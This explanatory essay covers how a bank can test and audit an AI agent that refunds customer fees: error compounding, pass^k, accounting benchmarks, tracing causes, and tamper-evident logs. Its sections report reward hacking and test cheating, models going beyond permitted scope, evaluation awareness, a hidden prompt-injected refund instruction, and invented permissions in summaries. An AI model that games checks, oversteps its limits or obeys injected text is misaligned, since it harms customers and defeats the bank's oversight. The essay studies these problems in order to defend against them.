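A low error rate per step can also produce a high error rate per task when the task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To do so 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.95% of steps right. A fee refund might take only five steps, but at 99% per step, the agent would still make a mistake on about 200 of the day's 4,000 complaints. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since an agent can notice and correct some mistakes before it posts anything.

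*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The more common pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so it suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but not a bank whose agent posts every attempt.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of the possible groups of k runs contain no failures:

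**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent gets a complaint right in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs, and 36 of them leave out the failed run, so pass^2 for that complaint is 36/45, or 80%.

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and uses tools that can change a database. The testers compare the final database with the correct one, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if the conversation was polite. Yao and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

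A pass^k score can also help show whether mistakes cluster. If two agents each succeed half the time, one with an even chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%, while one that is always right on half the tasks and always wrong on the rest has a pass^8 of 50%. A bank could use the second agent more safely, provided it could identify the complaints that agent gets wrong and send them to staff. It couldn't do this with the first agent, which is equally likely to fail on any complaint.

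Models have improved much since 2024. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed τ³-Banking, a banking successor to τ-bench, among its legacy evaluations. Researchers still use τ-bench to study consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours it partly because its long conversations give errors time to accumulate, and *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, measures success with pass^k. The useful score for a bank is its own agent's pass^k on its own complaints, which it can measure by running each replayed complaint eight or ten times.

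### AccountingBench and its successors

Bookkeeping errors can lead to more errors. In 2025 Penrose, a New York research company, tested models on a year of financial data from a real software business. In its benchmark, AccountingBench, the models closed the books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results in which the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. They later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before fully interpreting the source data. They then had difficulty correcting these entries and eventually stopped trying, which led to further errors.

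The models would have looked much better if the test had stopped after a month. The fee-refund agent could get worse in a similar way, because it reads each account's recent entries, which will come to include its own refunds. If it wrongly refunds a fee in January, it may treat that refund as a precedent in March. A shadow run can't reveal this problem, because the agent's refunds never enter the account history. To test for it, the bank would have to simulate several months on a copy of the ledger, where the agent can read its own earlier refunds.

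AccountingBench's results are no longer a good guide to what models can do. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 ranked first among 19 models on 101 accounting tasks from the software company DualEntry, including bank reconciliation and creating journal entries. Its accuracy was only 77.3% (Bacudo, 2026, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*).

*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, July 2026) describes a test on the books of Kurkiewicz's own company. A Chinese open-weight model entered 59 transactions in live accounting software and produced a UK tax return that was 7 pence out. Kurkiewicz sensibly also scored six details of every transaction, because errors in a total can cancel out. But the test covered only one quarter at one small company.

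The strongest result comes from Mercor, which supplies experts and data for AI development. It worked with the finance company Ramp to build *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of professional accounting tasks. Barton then tested Claude Opus 5 on simplified versions of four of these tasks in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (2026). Each involved finding the right numbers in a company's files at the end of a month and producing a table of results. Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

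This is impressive, but by the rule of three, 20 attempts prove little about rare errors. If the attempts were independent, Opus 5's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. If each task counts as one trial, it could be as high as 53%. The tasks also ended with a table, so Opus 5, unlike the models in AccountingBench, did not have to continue from its own earlier postings.

Progress on broader professional work has been just as fast. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of 24.0% on tasks from banking, consulting and law. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on an updated version of the benchmark.

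Very long tasks remain difficult for AI models. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Nearly every model scored zero in finance, where one task involves a mock company takeover and about 2,000 files. A fee complaint is much closer to Barton's tasks, because it is short and the necessary documents are usually at hand. A current model can probably judge most fee complaints correctly. The bank still has to find out how often its agent fails, and public benchmarks are far too small to measure that.

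### Passing a check without doing the work

A clean test record proves less if an agent can pass without making the right decision. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or a test to get a good result without completing the intended task.

For example, a bank might score the fee-refund agent by how few customers complain again, and the agent could score well by refunding everyone. Or the bank might ask an agent to reconcile two records that differ by £35. The agent could search for the missing £35, or it could post a £35 entry, which accountants call a plug, to make the records match. The reconciliation would then pass, but the original error would remain and the plug would be a second one.

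Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December 2026. The rates differ enormously between models, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

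These rates apply when a model has an opportunity to cheat, so they are not error rates for ordinary work. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes a warning from Gray Swan that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If one refund in 100 gave the fee-refund agent a chance to cheat, it would have 40 chances a day. At a rate of 0.8% it would cheat about once every three days, and at 62.8% about 25 times a day. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies.

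Telling a model the rules does not reliably prevent cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a run as cheating if the model went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI used another model to find the cheating and treats its counts as minimums because that model may have missed some.

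Testers sometimes leave the answer where the agent can find it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in real use. For example, a test that replays an old complaint might include a record of the refund a clerk later issued.

The bank can make cheating harder by keeping the scoring program and the correct answers where the agent can't read or change them. It should also score the final state of the copied ledger, as τ-bench does with its database, rather than the agent's report of what it did. Staff should examine some successes as well as the failures, because a successful cheat is recorded as a success.

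A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What a change does to old evidence

The rule of three describes the agent that took the test. If the bank changes the agent, some of the 120,000 clean decisions stop counting, and how many depends on the change:

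| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | What the bank should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Everything about the agent's judgement | All stored complaints, then a new shadow run |
| Instructions (the prompt) | Any decision the new wording might affect, which could be all of them | All stored complaints, then a shadow run if decisions change |
| Tool | Fault tests of that tool, and decisions that rely on its replies | The fault tests and every complaint that uses the tool |
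| Mandate | None within the old limits, but there is no evidence beyond them | Cases that the old limits excluded |

A wider mandate is an easy change to overlook, because the agent itself stays the same. If the bank raises the refund cap from £200 to £500, it has no evidence about refunds between those amounts. Each mistake can also cost more, so the bank may need a lower error rate than before.

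Retesting can take less time than the original test. The bank can store the complaints from the shadow run, along with the information available at the time, and give them to both the old and new versions. Staff then need to examine only the decisions that differ. If 240 of the 120,000 decisions differ, one person spending two minutes on each could review them in about a day.

Some decisions will differ by chance, so the bank should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 230 decisions, 240 differences between the old and new versions are about what chance would produce. If they differ on only 20, the change has had a real effect. The bank should add new complaints regularly so that developers don't tune the agent only to the stored ones.

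Stored complaints can't replace live testing after a change of model, so each change requires another six weeks (thirty working days) of testing. A bank that adopted a new model every three months would spend nearly half its time testing, and the evidence would expire soon after it was complete. It may do better to skip some releases and keep a model it understands, unless a new one fixes a serious fault.

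### Would a clerk pass the same test?

Supporters of agents can fairly object that no bank requires a clerk to decide 120,000 complaints without error before letting them refund a fee. A clerk gets some training, a spending limit and a supervisor. If clerks currently get 1% of 4,000 daily refunds wrong, they make 40 wrong entries a day, and those errors will continue while the bank waits for a perfect agent.

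Barton's study gives the objection some support. Twelve licensed CPAs, averaging about five and a half years' experience, attempted the tasks on which Opus 5 scored 100%. They scored about 37% on average, and the best of them scored lower than Opus 5. Opus 5 cost $0.21 per requirement met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

The gap exaggerates how bad accountants are at their jobs. The original tasks were meant to defeat AI models, so they contained hidden traps, and missing one number could ruin a score. The task authors had expected junior accountants to score only 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton warns that the tasks tested what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out work such as talking to clients. A fee complaint involves both kinds of work, because the agent may also have to find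 out what the customer was told.

A stronger reason to ask more of the agent is that its mistakes are more likely to share a cause. Suppose 50 clerks share the day's 4,000 complaints, and a new rule affects 200 of them. If one clerk misunderstands the rule, the bank makes about four wrong decisions a day, and a colleague may well notice. The bank makes 200 wrong decisions a day if an agent handling all the complaints misunderstands it. Clerks can also share an error, for instance after a misleading memo from a manager, but they won't usually all read the memo the same way. A bank can also replace the agent's judgement overnight by installing a new model, which it can't do with its whole staff.

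The objection is therefore right that the bank can't reasonably demand fewer mistakes from the agent than from the clerks it replaces, and the shadow run already measures both on the same complaints. But it is wrong about the amount of evidence needed. The bank should compare the clerks' error rate with the upper bound on the agent's error rate, assuming that the agent's mistakes cluster. If the clerks' error rate is 1% and there are 300 kinds of complaint, the agent in this example would only just qualify.

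The bank can keep adding to the evidence after launch. If staff check 100 randomly chosen refunds a day, 30 days without finding a mistake (3,000 refunds) would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.1%, if mistakes were independent. Random checks should also include refusals, because a customer wrongly refused a £35 refund may give up, and the ledger will have no record of the mistake.

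## Tracing a ledger entry back to its cause

When a random check finds a wrong refund, staff need to trace it to its cause and then identify the other entries with the same cause. Traceability overlaps with logging, data lineage and explainability, but none of them is enough alone.

Logging records events, but a bank can log every complaint, tool call and posting and still not know which complaint led to which posting if nothing links the records. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) defines data lineage as "the traceability of data from its origin to its final use". Lineage can trace a total in a report to the postings behind it, but not to the reason for any of them. Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output. Even a perfect explanation of why the model flagged a £35 fee as wrong would not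 show that the agent had authority to refund it, or that the money reached the right account.

### The links behind one refund

For each refund, the bank needs a record of every link between the customer's message and the reports that include the entry:

| Link | What the bank records | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer request | The message as it arrived, with the time | Staff can't tell a misread complaint from a false one |
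| Agent identity and version | The agent's own ID, its model version and its instructions | Staff can't match a faulty version to its entries |
| Mandate | The version in force and who issued it | Nobody can show that the agent had authority |
| Data retrieved | The account entries and fee schedule the agent read | Staff may judge the decision by today's schedule |
| Tool calls | Each call and reply in order, including failures | Retries look like separate decisions |
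| Rule checks | Each rule, its version and the result | Nobody can show that the £200 cap applied |
| Human approval | Who approved which amount and account, or a note that the mandate required no approval | A missing approval looks like an unnecessary one |
| Posting reference | The ledger's own number for the entry | The trail stops before the money moves |
| Downstream reports | The statement, interest calculation and totals that used the entry | Staff correct the ledger and miss the rest |

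The complaints system should issue one identifier when the message arrives, and every later system should store it with its own record. Ordinary software should pass the identifier along, because a model may get a digit wrong when copying a long number.

This identifier is tied to the complaint, while the idempotency key is tied to the fee. If a customer complains twice about the same £35 fee, the complaints have separate identifiers but share one key, so the ledger posts the refund once and staff can still find both complaints.

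The chain from a ledger entry back to its cause is hardest to keep intact where systems combine entries into a total. For example, the general ledger may receive one total for a night's 4,000 refunds, and that entry can't hold all 4,000 identifiers. The batch program therefore has to keep a list of the postings in each total.

### Tracing in both directions

Suppose a customer's balance is £35 too high. The posting's identifier leads to the complaint, the tool calls and the rule checks. Every check passed, but the agent had read a fee schedule, loaded at lunchtime, that mistakenly omitted the customer's fee. The agent reasoned correctly from wrong data, so retraining it would not fix the error.

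Suppose the bank learns that a new model version misapplies the rule on overdraft fees over bank holidays. The agent has posted 10,000 entries in the two and a half days since the bank released that version, but the bank had moved only a quarter of customers to it. Searching by date would return all 10,000 entries, while searching by model version would return about 2,500, and filtering those by fee type might leave 50. The bank can then follow the last link in the chain to find the statements and interest calculations that need correcting.

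Staff should run this search on decisions rather than postings, so that it also finds wrong refusals.

### Whose name goes on the entry

Attribution means knowing who or what took an action. In its letter to the FSB, JPMorganChase calls attribution foundational to its preventive controls. The bank wants to be able to see which person, program or other agent invoked, approved, configured or supervised an agent.

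Much of this information is lost if the agent uses a clerk's login, because its entries then look like the clerk's own. If the bank suspends the login to stop the agent, it also stops the clerk. Maker-checker controls can also fail, because an agent with two clerks' logins could prepare an entry under one and approve it under the other.

An identity of its own is not enough when one agent calls another. A general complaints agent might read a letter and ask the fee-refund agent to act, and the ledger would show only the second. JPMorganChase recommends recording how authority passes between agents, in what it calls "delegated-lineage records". For one refund, the record might look like this:

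| Who holds the authority | Who granted it | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints agent | Head of complaints | Request refunds of up to £200 for personal customers |
| Fee-refund agent | Complaints agent | Refund one £35 fee on one account, before 5 pm |

Each row should allow no more than the one above it. A program can check this before the refund posts, and an investigator can repeat the check years later.

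### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator might rerun the agent on the same complaint to find the cause, but the agent may decide differently, partly because of sampling. Operators can usually turn sampling off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero.

A model's output can still vary at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model writes, and that word then affects the rest of the answer. The decision on a £35 fee could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

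Exact replay is possible but can reduce throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a small model in 1,000 runs, but its first implementation cut throughput by about 61.5%. The operator also has to know many details of the original run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the revisions of the model and of the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the serving software, the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the batch policy. A bank that rents its model can see few of these details, and the supplier may withdraw the model.

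The bank should therefore store the input and output of each model call, as *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends. The record should include the instructions, the tool descriptions, the full message history, the model's reply and the result of every tool call. Staff can then feed the stored reply to the refund tool on a copy of the ledger and confirm that the tool behaves as it did before. This establishes what happened without running the model again.

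### Finding the step that mattered

A complete record does not by itself identify the step that caused an error. Shah describes a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the mistake is the decision to refund, one step earlier. Having another model read the transcript is a poor way to find the mistaken step. In the first tests on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of agent failures, the best method picked the right step about 14% of the time.

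In Shah's method, the investigator keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the agent redo the step many times, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Suppose the wrong refund recurs in 20 of 50 runs when the agent redoes the decision, and in all 50 when it redoes the confirmation letter. The decision was then the last point at which the agent could have avoided the error. These runs need simulated tools so that they don't issue real refunds.

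The method can mislead, as Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows with a simulated chain of four steps. Steps 0 and 2 are coin tosses that affect nothing. Step 1 retrieves a value, a₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Step 3 copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise, giving a₃. The outcome is the average of the two:

**y = (a₁ + a₃) / 2**

If the investigator reruns step 0 and all later steps, the expected outcome is ½. Rerunning from step 1 also gives ½, so a step that did nothing looks as influential as the retrieval.

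Reusing the original random numbers in the later steps solves this, because redoing step 0 then changes nothing. But suppose step 3 reversed the value in the original run, as it does one time in ten. Then a₃ = 1 − a₁ and the outcome is ½ whatever the retrieval returns, so the decisive step appears to have had no effect.

Mahale also ran Shah's rule on the chain, and the two approaches identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule picked the tool call, where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's approach usually picked the retrieval, which made the difference to the outcome. Both answers are useful, but a bank has to know which kind of step it is looking for. It should also avoid clearing a step based on a single run. Mahale did not test a deployed system, so how often this matters in practice is unknown.

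The paper also points out a gap in EU law. People affected by certain decisions of high-risk AI systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. In July, however, the EU postponed until 2 December 2027 the duty to keep the logs that could support such an explanation. Neither rule is likely to cover the fee-refund agent, which is probably not high-risk.

### Why the agent's own reasons are not proof

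Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A bank should keep this text because it is easy to store and often helps investigators decide where to look, but it may not describe what caused the action.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) measured the internal activity of two small open models before they had written any reasoning. From that activity, a simple classifier could predict with high accuracy whether the model would call a tool. The researchers then altered the activity to push the model towards the opposite choice, and succeeded in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked for a song from a model whose only tool was a volume control. The model normally declined, but after the push its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100 as the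 right response.

Questioning the agent afterwards may also fail to reveal why it made an entry. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined three cases in which an agent moving through a grid walked into a wall. When asked separately, the model correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. An agent that had ignored the fee schedule might likewise cite it accurately when staff asked about the refund.

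Some evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which the stated reasoning of three 2025-generation reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, was substantially more faithful than that of other models. But the test used only one kind of hint, on multiple-choice questions.

Changing the input and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. Staff could test a disputed refund the same way, by deleting the customer's claim about a branch manager's promise and running the complaint 30 times. If refunds fell from 28 to 2, the claim had driven the decision, regardless of the reason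 the agent gave.

A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2. That is reasonable for a dispute, but investigating every refund would cost the bank up to $8,000 a day. They also found reasoning models whose written reasoning hid the real cause, even though no one had planted a cue. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another model predict how the first would respond to changed inputs, so a bank can't yet rely on those tools instead.

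### Recording what moves inside an agent

A record of tool calls and reasoning leaves out much of what shapes a long-running agent's decisions. An agent that handles complaints all day eventually accumulates more text than its model can read at once. The surrounding software then replaces older messages with a summary, and a log of tool calls would not show what the summary omitted.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call such movements state transfers. (This is Deep Shah, not the Jaineet Shah who wrote *Causal Agent Replay*.) They propose a record at each of eight transfers, written by the surrounding software because the model may misreport what it read:

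| Transfer | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a complaint | Source, level of trust and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text |
| Context assembly | Software loads instructions and saved notes | Hashes of each, and which notes it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces old messages | Limits and identifiers kept or dropped, and where the full text is |
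| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later | Its source, its writer and any verification |
| Consolidation | Software merges several notes | The source and authority of each, and which are out of date |
| Action | The agent calls the refund tool | Arguments, approval, and how often that approval has been used |
| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | Which versions of the files, messages, memory and server cache it restored |
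| Delegation | The agent passes a task to another | The task, the permissions and the result |

A transfer of information can fail by letting in unchecked content, such as an instruction hidden in a complaint. It can also lose information in rewriting, as when a summary omits the rule that business accounts need a person, or restore only part of an earlier state. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which text from a cancelled task remained in the model server's cache and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

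A summary can also add false information. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models office and coding tasks with a separate record of what they were allowed to do. In one set of fresh tests, 14 of 1,094 summaries by one model stated permissions that did not exist, compared with 1 of 1,044 by another. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Agents given summaries with such errors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the number fell to 7. In a later set of runs, it fell less, from 17 to 11 of 48. The refund tool should therefore look up every approval in the bank's own register and never accept the agent's notes as evidence of approval.

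The proposed records add very little delay. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 of them and found medians of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes. Their paper also cites figures from earlier work, including about 48 microseconds to log an action and 8.3 milliseconds to scan it first. Their own timings cover only checks that ordinary code can make. Checking whether a summary has kept a rule in different words requires another model call, which takes far longer.

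They also ran 240 simulated tasks and planted a fault in half of them. The full records caught 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, and identified the step at fault in the same share of faulty runs. A log of tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults. The comparison favours their design, because they planted the kinds of fault it was built to record. This shows that a log of tool calls misses most of these faults, but not how often they would occur in a bank.

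### What external auditors need

External auditors also have to trace the bank's entries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies with securities listed in the US, which include some foreign banks. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, on fraud, directs auditors to find out who can initiate entries and what approvals those entries need, then to select entries and examine the support for them. Signs of an improper entry include a round amount, little or no explanation, and a preparer who does not usually make entries. Auditors can't rely on the last sign if an agent shares a clerk's login, because the agent's entries appear under the clerk's name.

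A single £35 refund is too small to worry an auditor, but 4,000 a day for 250 working days add up to £35 million a year, which could matter to a small bank's accounts.

The auditor also has to know that the list of entries is complete, since a sample from a partial list proves little. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus Points a Lens on Journal Entries* reports that its staff continue to find many deficiencies in this kind of work, and King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists failure to test completeness among the common ones. With a shared identifier, the auditor can match every successful refund tool call to a posting and every refund posting to a call, and then seek an explanation for any that don't match.

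The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard on companies' internal controls, recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as staff. An auditor can use the chain behind a refund for a walkthrough. The standard ranks asking people as the weakest type of evidence, never sufficient alone, and performing the control again as the strongest. An agent's account of its reasons is at best a form of asking. The auditor can repeat the £200 check exactly, but not the agent's judgement.

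*AS 2201* lets auditors rely on last year's test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed and the controls over changes and access still work. The £200 check could qualify, but the agent is unlikely to, because its model and instructions change often.

An auditor usually receives customers' messages through the bank, so the reliability of those messages matters too. Amendments described in the Federal Register (2024) set out how auditors should evaluate outside information that a company supplies electronically. Subject to approval by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they were to apply to financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. That evaluation would be much easier if the bank kept each complaint in its original form as well as the agent's summary.

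### The Basel data principles

Many banks are weakest at the last link in the chain, from the ledger to the bank's reports. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not add up their risks quickly or accurately. The Basel Committee responded with the *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239. According to a summary by the consultancy Protiviti, banks should have strong governance of risk data and systems that work in a crisis as well as in normal times. Under another principle, risk data should be accurate and reliable.

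The principles concern totals such as a bank's exposure to one borrower, so they don't require a bank to explain a single refund. But a bank that can't trace its reported figures back to the ledger also can't find every report that a wrong entry has affected. The largest banks had three years to comply, but Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, notes that the work was still unfinished ten years after the deadline. In its 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee blames old systems, scattered data and the effort of keeping lineage up to date. A bank with these problems should probably map the reports that use fee income and deposits before its agent starts posting, rather than wait for a complete map of its data.

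### Cost and privacy

Keeping these records takes little storage. If each refund involved ten transfers at 524 bytes each, a full day would produce about 21 megabytes, and a year of 250 days about 5 gigabytes. Even 100 kilobytes of messages and model output per refund would add only 100 gigabytes a year. Changing old systems that have no field for the identifier costs more than the storage. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* argues that controls added later, under pressure, usually cost more and work less well. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, but the point is convincing here because a bank cannot later recover an identifier it never stored.

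Privacy is the more serious objection, since complaints are full of personal details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and keyed hashes in the trace and the full text in a restricted or encrypted store. Nobody can compute a keyed hash without the secret key. With ordinary hashes, anyone could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit UK account numbers and look for a match.

Separate storage also lets the bank delete a complaint and keep the rest of the chain. The entry would still lead to the agent, the mandate and the approval, but nobody could test the decision again. The bank should therefore keep the complaint for as long as the customer can dispute the refund. Shah and Kathrotia say the bank must keep any text that has fed an agent's long-term memory for as long as that memory exists. The fee-refund agent can avoid this requirement by having no long-term memory, which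 it doesn't need because the ledger already holds every refund it has made.

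## Audit logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

The records behind a refund are useful evidence only if nobody has changed them, and some people with access may have a reason to do so. A developer who released a faulty version of the fee-refund agent might want the audit log to name the previous version. A reviewer who approved a wrong refund might want the approval removed. In a dispute with a customer or a regulator, the bank itself may benefit from an altered log, so its assurance that nobody has changed the records is weak evidence.

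### What "immutable" means

Software suppliers often call a log "immutable". They usually mean that it is append-only, write-once or tamper-evident, and each of these leaves a different way to change a record:

| Type | How it works | How someone could still change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | The software accepts new records and has no command to edit or delete old ones | By editing the underlying files |
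| Write-once | The storage refuses to overwrite or erase a record, sometimes until a set date | By replacing the device or changing its settings |
| Tamper-evident | Each record affects a mathematical fingerprint of the log | By simply editing it, though a later check will show a mismatch |

Append-only and write-once storage are meant to prevent changes, but they are only as reliable as the software or device that enforces the restriction. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) raised this objection to write-only hardware and argued that whoever keeps a log should have to prove that it is intact. A tamper-evident log makes such a proof possible, but it does not prevent changes and reveals them only if somebody checks.

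The methods work well together because a write-once copy preserves the original record, and the fingerprint shows which version is genuine if two copies differ. The log in MAS's SAFR design is both append-only and tamper-evident.

### The ledger's history and the agent's log

The agent's decisions need a separate audit log because the ledger records only postings, including the reversing entries that correct mistakes. For a £35 refund, the ledger records the debit, the credit and the time, while the audit log records the proposal, the checks and any approval. If the agent refuses a refund, or the refund tool blocks a request for £5,000, the ledger has no record of it.

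Refunds that posted appear in both records, so the bank can check one against the other. This works only if different people control the records, because an administrator with full access to both could alter them to match.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and for modern functions nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

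**h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1))**

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose a log has three records. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while the widely used function SHA-256 produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|
| 1. Refund £35 to account A | h(1) = 7c1e |
| 2. Refund £35 to account B | h(2) = b930 |
| 3. Refuse a refund to account C | h(3) = e258 |

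If someone changes "account B" to "account D" in record 2, a checker that recomputes h(2) gets 41f7, which doesn't match the stored b930. The culprit could replace b930 with 41f7, but h(3) depends on h(2), so the checker would then get d06a for h(3) instead of the stored e258. To hide the change within the log, the culprit has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end. Because the last hash depends on every record, anyone who has kept a copy of e258 can detect a change to any of the three records.

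*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, also includes a sequence number in each hash. Its checker reports where the chain first breaks and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or an altered record, so staff can tell a deletion from an edit.

Haber and Stornetta (1991) introduced the idea of linking hashes in *How to time-stamp a digital document*. Digital files are easy to alter, so they wanted to "time-stamp the data, not the medium". Their methods make it infeasible for a user to backdate a document, even with the time-stamping service's help.

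*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect existing log records from an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine protects each record with a secret key, computes the next key from it with a one-way function and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine at noon can forge records from then on, but can't recover the morning's keys, and so can't read the morning's records or change them undetected.

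### Proving one record among a million

The fee-refund agent makes 4,000 entries a day, or a million in a year of 250 working days. Suppose a customer disputes a refund from January, and an ombudsman holds only the last hash from December. The bank would have to hand over every later record so that the ombudsman could recompute the hash chain and confirm that the January record is genuine. That would be slow and would reveal other customers' complaints.

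A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems. Software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the calculation is:

- e = H(a, b)
- f = H(c, d)
- root = H(e, f)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the bank gives the ombudsman record 3 and two hashes, d and e. The ombudsman hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f to get the root. If the result matches a root that the bank lodged earlier, the record is genuine. The ombudsman never sees the other three records.

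Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n records contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million records it contains 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) applied Merkle trees to time-stamping. Crosby and Wallach later designed one for logs that keep growing. It lets auditors who don't trust the log-keeper demand proof that a particular record is still present and that today's log is consistent with the one they saw yesterday. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. The fee-refund agent would take 80 years to make that many entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees to protect billions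 of certificates.

### Four cases that hashes miss

Hashes protect log entries from the moment the software computes them. They don't show whether the log was accurate or complete to begin with, and they give little protection against someone who can recompute them all.

| What happens | Why the hashes still match | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software writes a false record | They covered the false version from the start | Capture events outside the agent |
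| The software never logs an event | No hash ever covered the event | Sequence numbers and reconciliation with the ledger |
| Someone cuts off the end of the log | Each remaining record still fits the one before | A copy of the latest number and hash, kept elsewhere |
| An administrator rebuilds the whole chain | The new hashes are correct for the new records | Hashes lodged earlier with another party |

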